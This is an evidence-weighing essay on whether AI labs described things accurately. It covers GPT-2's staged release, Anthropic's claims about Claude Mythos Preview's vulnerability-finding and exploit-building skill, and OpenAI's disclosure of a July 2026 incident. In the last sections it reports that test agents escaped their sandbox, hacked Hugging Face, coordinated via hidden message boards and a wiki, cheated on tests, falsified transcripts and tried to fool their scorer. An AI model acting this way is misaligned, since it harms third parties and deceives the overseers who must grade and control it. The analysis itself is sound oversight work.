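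OpenAI defended itself by saying it had openly declared an experiment in publication norms, the customs that govern what researchers make public. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI staff and others had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing. The same year, OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published. Both documents predate GPT-2, which makes it unlikely that the company invented the concern to promote the model.

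Shevlane's interviews support parts of both accounts. A senior OpenAI employee, whom he calls Cameron, said that OpenAI withheld the model because of possible misuse, but also as "a symbolic thing", to show that a lab could depart from the default. Cameron recalled that the fake news GPT-2 wrote about Brexit alarmed his colleagues. He also recalled seeing that Google was working on similar text generation and thinking, "We should try and frame this." Wanting to frame a public debate is a wish for attention, though it isn't the same as wanting to sell something. Cameron was also defending his own decision, a year or more after making it.

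OpenAI's conduct over the following nine months is better evidence of its motives than the dramatic announcement, which a sincere lab or a cynical one might have made. A lab that only wanted headlines had little reason to negotiate access agreements with four research institutions, or to publish findings that made its original warning look overdone. On the other hand, OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 in 2019, so it lost no revenue by waiting. The concern was probably sincere, and OpenAI promoted it in a way that was bound to bring publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, came close to this view when he praised the intent but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

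Shevlane also identifies a difficulty that any lab in this position would face. A powerful new ability brings its inventor scientific credit, but it may also endanger the public. A lab that warns of the danger is therefore also claiming the credit, even if it doesn't mean to, and rival researchers will take the warning as a boast.

Some of the alarm came from outside OpenAI. Zelikman quotes Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, who said the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech". This is a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's post. The Next Web's reporter, who had mocked the coverage in February, tried the 774-million-parameter version in August and wrote that he was "legitimately terrified".

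### Which of the feared harms appeared

In 2024, Clark concluded that every misuse OpenAI had predicted had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects so far than OpenAI had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was probably the mass production of low-grade content for money, which OpenAI had not predicted. Clark helped write the 2019 announcement and now works at Anthropic. He therefore has reasons to conclude that the predictions came true, so his admission that the timing and severity were wrong deserves more trust.

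OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, the successor it opened to outside developers in 2020, fits this account. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. The 2019 list had included spam but not the racist fantasies.

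None of these accounts attributes a serious harm to GPT-2 itself. Some harm may have gone unnoticed, but on this evidence the model was not too dangerous to release. Waiting may still have been reasonable, since OpenAI did not know this in February 2019 and lost little by waiting. Clark's main criticism of the decision is that OpenAI had done too few experiments. It had tested whether people believed synthetic news, for example, but had no evidence for its warning about impersonation.

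OpenAI has since changed its account of the episode. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", which it links to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, replied that this belief had played no part (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and he objected to a standard under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Brundage was defending his own work, and OpenAI by then had products to release. The documents from 2019 favour Brundage's account, because they justify the delay by the risk of misuse and the need for better publication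 norms and do not mention a sudden jump.

### GPT-2 as evidence about later warnings

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public. The next day, surprisetalk (2026) posted a link to a February 2019 Slate article on the forum Hacker News, under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. One commenter put the episode first in a list of "classic OpenAI moments" and complained of years of overhyping, but also said they loved using OpenAI's coding tool. People who favour caution can cite the same history, as Brundage did, as an example of a lab releasing a model in steps and learning from each one. They can also point out that the predicted misuses did happen, though later than expected.

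A single false alarm should change a listener's mind only a little. A listener who has no idea how often companies warn about harmless models might treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. That listener's average estimate is 50%, and one false alarm raises it to 67%. If companies warn about dangerous models 95% of the time, a warning is then about 1.4 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, down from 1.9 times. But a fair count must also include harmless models released without a warning, which are easily forgotten. OpenAI released the original GPT that way in 2018, and counting it brings the estimate back to 50%.

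Even this calculation treats the models as interchangeable. GPT-2 was hard to misuse because its text often became incoherent and because most people interested in using it for spam or propaganda lacked the skill to build a working operation around it. Neither limitation would offer much protection against a model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help.

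## How well did Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos hold up?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic would first give it to a few dozen organisations so they could repair their own code. Within two months a government institute, several security companies and academic researchers had tested Mythos Preview or tried to match its results with cheaper models, so there is much more outside evidence about it than there was about GPT-2 in 2019.

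### What Anthropic announced

The programme's launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, offered up to $100 million in free usage, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic limited access because the skills that help defenders repair software also help criminals and hostile governments break into it. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. It also needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test them on a less capable Claude Opus model. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it could do so safely.

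The announcement made four claims: Mythos Preview could find flaws that experts and automated tools had missed for years, it could turn flaws into working attacks (exploits), it was far better at this than other models, and general release would be unsafe without better safeguards. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, as Anthropic had said of Claude Opus 4.6 a month earlier.

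Anyone can check some of Anthropic's evidence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, describes two software flaws that have since been fixed, so outsiders can inspect them. One is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The other is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues concede that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit, so it is less alarming than its place on the launch page suggests.

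Most of the evidence was secret, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. The figure of "thousands" of severe flaws therefore depends on an extrapolation. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Anthropic then estimated the total by assuming that the remaining reports were as reliable. They may not be, because the company sent the bugs it considered most severe to reviewers first.

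Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for some of the secret flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it will no longer match if anyone alters the document. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which meant by 20 August for any flaw reported by 7 April. The hashes show that Anthropic had already written the documents when it made its claims, so it could not invent the evidence later, but they can't show that the flaws are real.

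### Firefox and curl

The best evidence that Mythos Preview finds real flaws comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of the model, according to a Mozilla statement quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. A previous collaboration using Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*.

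A reader of Schneier's blog objected that Mozilla's release notes marked only three bugs as "found with Claude". The number is probably that low because Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff report into a few combined entries, so the notes contain far fewer entries than there were bugs.

Mozilla works with Anthropic and gains some publicity from the result, but few companies would exaggerate the number of holes in their own product. Mozilla also limited its claim. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes it as having seen no bugs "that couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher". The model's advantage was finding so many so quickly, and its reports were also reliable. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla says that a few months earlier, open-source projects knew AI bug reports mostly as "unwanted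 slop".

The result for curl, a data-transfer program installed in phones, cars and televisions, was very different. Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl already documents, and one was a bug but not a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the hype around the model had been primarily marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, quotes him as seeing "no evidence" that Mythos found more advanced issues than earlier tools had found.

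These results are compatible, because the number of flaws a scan finds depends on how many remain and how hard people look, as well as on the model. Suppose a program once had 100 flaws that AI could find. If earlier tools have already removed 97 of them, even a perfect model will find only three. curl was in a similar position, since other AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including about a dozen confirmed vulnerabilities. Firefox is a far larger program, and Mozilla's engineers had worked on it intensively since February, using a system that ran the code to check whether each suspected bug was real, while curl got a single report.

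The curl result is good evidence that earlier AI tools were already strong, but little evidence of how Mythos would do on code those tools had not searched. The Firefox result doesn't show how much Mythos improved on Opus 4.6, because nobody has reported how many of the 271 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found with the same effort. Epoch AI found a similar problem in the wider figures. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded severe vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise must come from the large amount of searching that the $100 million of free usage paid for.

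XBOW, which sells automated security testing, made a fairer comparison by giving both models the same code. It takes open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities, freezes them at the vulnerable version, and lets a model take up to 80 actions against each. The model passes only if it shows it can exploit the vulnerability. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. If Opus had missed 40 out of 100 without the source code, Mythos would have missed about 23. The improvement is large, but the test measures finding and exploiting flaws together.

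### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Within two days of the announcement, AISLE, another security company, reported that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had presented. AISLE has its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so it competes with Mythos and gains if customers decide that the system around a model matters more than the model. But it published its transcripts, so others can check the results.

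In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort explains that AISLE took two flaws Anthropic had made public, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. It isolated the faulty code, added some context, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. One model explained it fully and another partly, while a model that had done well on FreeBSD called the OpenBSD code robust.

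A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE repeated this check three times on each of six models and published the results. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter much more when nobody knows where the flaw is. Suppose a model checks a program with 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), ten of them faulty. Even if it caught all ten and raised false alarms on sound functions at only a tenth of the rate in AISLE's test, someone would still have to sort through more than 600 false alarms to find the real flaws.

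Two other companies gave the models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes tests of five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same two flaws. Semgrep first asked each model to find the vulnerability in the whole file, and then to look at the faulty function alone. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security also started from the whole file, but had the model divide it into chunks and assigned a separate agent to inspect each one. Both companies sell security products for software developers.

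| Test | What the model was given | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty code, with context | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the type of flaw in every run | Opus 4.6 fully correct in 1 of 8 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No fully correct answer in 40 runs | No fully correct answer in 40 runs |
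| Vidoc Security | The whole file, split into chunks by the model | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each correct in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 correct in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. The most likely reason is that Vidoc had it examine one small piece of code at a time. This supports AISLE's view that the system around a model matters a great deal. Vidoc also tested three other examples. Both models reproduced one and only partly reproduced the other two.

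All three companies chose the file or function because they already knew it contained a flaw. Anthropic's agents also worked on one file at a time, but they had to choose which files to search. Public models could probably have found some of the flaws Anthropic showcased if someone had organised the search well. Nobody has shown that these models could have found thousands of flaws, or done so without overwhelming maintainers with false reports.

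### Building working attacks

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks. Semgrep's *Mythos*, a reply to the sceptics, calls this ability the model's biggest advance. The outside evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for the claim about finding flaws.

Anthropic tested whether its models could turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29. The day after the launch, Gary Marcus fairly objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that this test was much easier than a real attack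 because the sandbox, a barrier that confines a web page's code, was off.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark published in May, left the defences on and tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. For each flaw, the model got a description, the patch that fixed it, and 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. A program then checked for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached the last milestone on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight public models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw and only when using OpenAI's own coding tool.

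Lee, who studies browser exploits, was also impressed by how Mythos solved one of the problems. He and another expert had considered the same plan and dismissed it as too complex.

These tests were not fully independent. Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. They have published the transcripts for the public models but not for Mythos. The tests also didn't measure whether the models could find new flaws, since every model had the patch. Full success meant controlling one browser tab, not the whole computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* quotes someone involved with the benchmark warning against assuming similar results for web applications.

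A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers more kinds of software but turns some defences off. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran these trials too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

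AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on a second network, which simulated an industrial control system.

The simulated company was an easy target. The model began with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Many organisations are weakly defended, so the finding is serious, but it does not support predictions that amateurs could use the model to take down a power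 grid.

### How far ahead was it?

Marcus also argued that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Whether he is right depends partly on which version of Mythos people compared. Epoch AI points out that outsiders had tested both an early version of Mythos Preview and the much stronger one that the Glasswing partners received, and that some of the confusion came from treating the two as one model.

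AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in a May retest, the newer version of Mythos took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial network in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10, the same as the early Mythos. With so few attempts, the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos could be luck. If the two were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, Mythos would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. Its success on the industrial network, which no model had completed before, is stronger evidence that it is more capable.

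Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is probably a matter of months, but its size is uncertain because the intervals overlap. A combined index can also hide a larger gap in one skill, such as the gap on ExploitBench.

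Anthropic presented its lead as temporary. In April it warned that other developers would soon have similar models, and in May Cheng and colleagues expected such models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic later reported that its public models could already build exploits from published patches when it turned their safeguards off, though fewer than Mythos could.

Cost narrows the lead further. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of an Opus model, according to Ziegler. On XBOW's benchmarks, it did not give the best results for the money, and customers would often do better to let GPT-5.5 work for longer. The launch page also does not mention that Mythos Preview tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings, or that it correctly judged whether a command was safe to run on a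 customer's site only 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6.

Ziegler's conclusion that Mythos needs the right tools around it is also XBOW's sales pitch. But XBOW had little to gain from finding that Mythos was often not worth its high price, since Anthropic had given XBOW early access and XBOW's product uses many models.

### The critics' interests

Schneier's opinion changed as evidence came in. His *Published Articles* lists his interviews by date, including one from 9 April titled "Claude Mythos Is Mostly 'Marketing Hype'". On 29 April he called the Firefox result "an extraordinary number" and agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can get patches to users quickly. By 25 May he was describing Mythos as both real and marketing.

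Schneier is reportedly an adviser to AISLE, a competitor whose tests he cited when he dismissed Mythos. The evidence is a LinkedIn listing, so the claim deserves some caution, but if it is right, listeners should have been told. The tie would not make AISLE's tests wrong, and it would make his later praise for the Firefox result more credible, since that praise did nothing for AISLE.

Stenberg's interests are less obvious. A short list of flaws reflects well on curl, and he had spent months dealing with AI-generated reports, both good and bad. He got the scan for free and had no competing product. He also limited his conclusion to one codebase and acknowledged that Mythos might do better elsewhere. People who quoted him often left out that qualification. He never used the model himself, and more or longer scans might have found more flaws.

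Marcus has argued for years that language models are less capable than their makers suggest, so his reputation gains when a launch turns out to be hype. He published his three reasons the day after the announcement, before AISI or Lee and Brumley had reported any results. One was that open models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. They could recognise an isolated flaw, but AISLE acknowledged that it had not tested whether they could find and exploit one from start to finish.

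Many of those who supported Anthropic's claims also had interests at stake. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. It had free access to Mythos, and its business grows when companies worry about AI attacks. Its statement also covered OpenAI's models, so it is poor evidence that Mythos had an advantage over them.

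### A shortage of computing power?

Another explanation for the restricted launch is that Anthropic lacked enough chips to serve such a large model to everyone and presented the shortage as caution. The model's high price makes this plausible, and a company that can't meet demand loses little by delaying a release.

The free usage doesn't show that Anthropic had enough capacity for a general release. It was worth $100 million, which is less than 1% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and a general release could have required more capacity than the company had.

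Anthropic's choice of users is more informative. If it had only been short of chips, it could have raised the price further or kept the model for its biggest customers. Instead, it gave the model to organisations whose software many people depend on, including open-source projects that could never have paid for it. It also kept restrictions on hacking after it put models of the same class on general sale. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, with looser filters for those it had vetted. A chip shortage would not explain rules that depend on what a customer wants to do with the model, though it could still have affected how long the public had to wait.

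### Was it unsafe to release?

The case for holding the model back relies mainly on its ability to build exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Building one usually takes expertise, but Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had it by morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how often such attempts failed. But the results from AISI and ExploitBench make the account believable, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, sided with Anthropic on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

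Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released it. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but many of those benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the two models, and GPT-5.5 was much worse at the skill that most concerned Anthropic. On the evidence available, Mythos Preview would have given unskilled attackers substantial help, and a temporary restriction was reasonable. How much damage a general release would have done is unknown.

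Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, two months after the announcement. According to mythos.one, an unofficial site that is not a strong source, the release also included a version called Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus described the pattern as "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to GPT-2. He noted that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now run Anthropic. He wrote that the world had not ended and that a model that had been too dangerous in April was suddenly for sale with "some guardrails" added. Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime.

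The release followed the plan Anthropic had published in April to develop safeguards and then offer models of this class widely. By late May, Anthropic had also set up a programme to let vetted security professionals bypass its stricter filters. As with GPT-2, the lack of a disaster before the public had access is almost no evidence about the model's danger.

Marcus has a better point about the speed. Defenders had two months to fix the flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them at the start. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities in April and May shows that defenders were busy, but a patch doesn't protect people who haven't installed it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned 21 patches for the core of Windows into eight complete exploits. A two-month head start could have dealt with only part of the problem Anthropic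 described.

The new models were also no weaker. In the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. If general release was unsafe in April, it was safe in June only if the filters worked. When a filter sends dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, attackers get roughly what they could already get, but if they can easily trick the filter, they get the stronger model.

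An absence of major attacks after June could mean either that the warning was exaggerated or that the filters worked. Anthropic does not stop all policy violations, as the estimate in its prospectus shows, but that estimate covers all its models and does not count hacking separately. To judge the release, outsiders would need to know how often attackers got past the filters and what they did next. Most of that evidence is in Anthropic's logs, as is much of the evidence about later incidents involving Mythos 5 during testing.

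## How accurately did OpenAI and Anthropic describe their containment failures?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The models were doing hacking exercises that should have been cut off from the internet, but they got online. Both companies published a first account within days of discovering the problem and a much fuller one a month or more later, so readers can check the early statements against the later ones. In OpenAI's case, a victim's own records provide another check.

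### What the victim could and could not know

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials. An AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, and Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events. The company had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible.

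There is very strong evidence that the break-in happened. Hugging Face looks after other people's data, so it had little reason to invent one, and it published its account five days before OpenAI did. It had also gone to the police by then, which is hard to explain if OpenAI made up the episode to advertise its models.

The same records are poor evidence about the model. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but not what instructions they had, which safeguards were off, or what reasoning they wrote before acting. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or an open model with no rules. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI had lowered the safeguards itself for a test. Hugging Face's logs would also look much the same whether the agents knew they were attacking a real company or thought it was part of the exercise.

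Hugging Face has interests too. It argued that defenders should keep a capable model they can run on their own machines, because the commercial models it first tried had refused to help analyse the attack. That may be good advice, but it also suits a company whose business is hosting open models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He was vouching for the people at OpenAI, not describing what the agents were trying to do.

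### How OpenAI's account changed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) took responsibility in a post headed "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline is true, since the two companies were working together by then, but it omits that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted this in the text, where it called the incident "unprecedented" and described its findings as preliminary.

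Some of OpenAI's account looks worse in light of later reports. OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment", which is an odd description of an environment its models had just escaped. It also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true, but the team discovered it late. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. To its credit, OpenAI found evidence of its own role on 20 July and published the next day.

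OpenAI's post blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", a phrase that Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated the same day. Most readers would take "pre-release" to mean that OpenAI planned to release the model. A week later, OpenAI explained that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. OpenAI's August report, as quoted by CyberScoop, described the model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI's first account left out this training, which makes it much easier to understand why the agents kept trying.

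Executives at other AI companies soon demanded more detail, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name, and a few more accounts during other tests. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) said the update showed that the incident had affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported. On 29 July OpenAI added that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of the attack, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

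OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It called the episode a "warning shot" and said it "should never have occurred". Most importantly, it revealed that in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board, through which agents meant to work separately could communicate. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their team fixed the faults it knew of, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

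None of this was in the July post. The staff who wrote it may not have known, because earlier that month the information had not reached the people who needed it. OpenAI also described its responsibility in two different ways on the same day. Forlini quotes the company's assessment that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but OpenAI wrote in the blog post that they "should have".

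"Warning shot" is a much franker description than "partner to address", and OpenAI backed it up by pausing some of its training. But the phrase also shifts attention from the company to the technology. OpenAI called the incident a warning "for us and for the world" and predicted that other developers' models would soon be as capable, which may well be right. The attack also depended on OpenAI's own decisions, however. It had tools for monitoring the reasoning that models write as they work, and used them on much of its other research, but not on these tests. A company that monitored an equally capable model during such tests might have noticed the problem in May.

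OpenAI published the 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* with the blog post. Forlini points out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and is less technical than the post-mortem Hugging Face had published on 29 July. Without the instructions, readers can't judge whether the agents disobeyed an explicit limit or OpenAI never set one.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

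In early September Reuters reported another incident, which OpenAI then confirmed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, making more than 15,000 edits. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. As Nolan reports it, this denial did not address the claim about executives.

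OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki incident. If it knew before 26 August, it reported selectively, because its "full" account was complete only about Hugging Face. In its defence, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, the company said that it had treated misalignment (models behaving in ways their makers did not intend) as a research question to cover in system cards, and that it was "past time" to set standards for reporting such incidents.

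This has some merit. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, and defacing a little-used website is far less serious than breaking into a company. But according to Representative Pat Ryan, he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of any similar cases, and it refused to answer. OpenAI could have answered them even without a reporting standard. It also sent the European Commission a report on the wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have filed it only after journalists started asking.

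Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue" and now saw that misaligned behaviour had driven it. In July it had written of "a small number of cases", but by now it had notified dozens of outside parties about its models' activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It still considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe.

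### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, conducted the only published outside investigation of how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclose its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period.

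They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They did not examine the earlier episodes during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation, or its planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI gave a complete account of its own mistakes.

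Even within that week, the evidence had gaps. The datasets missed a small fraction of the agents' messages. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on what they call "often-unreliable" AI agents for much of the analysis. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, although every case they saw was small. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

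The inquiry's main correction was to OpenAI's account of the motive. In July OpenAI had written that the models attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were taking. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because some of the benchmark's flaws can't be exploited, and they expected the automatic scorer to check whether they had reached their answers honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer OpenAI was using didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

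This correction makes the incident more worrying. An agent that tries to disguise how it got an answer is trying to mislead the people who grade it, which is worse than taking a shortcut by looking the answer up. Those people rely on the agent's records to keep it under control. OpenAI included the finding in its own August post, but the post still listed looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack.

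The inquiry also found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many joined even though they recognised it was outside their task. OpenAI's post quotes others that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The low share that joined is not very reassuring, because most agents may never have come across the board.

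Nolan collected the main criticisms of the terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is partly fair, since OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the agents' first message board, but the investigators did get the contents of the one used for the attack. Representative Greg Casar, who has been pushing for stricter regulation of AI companies, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

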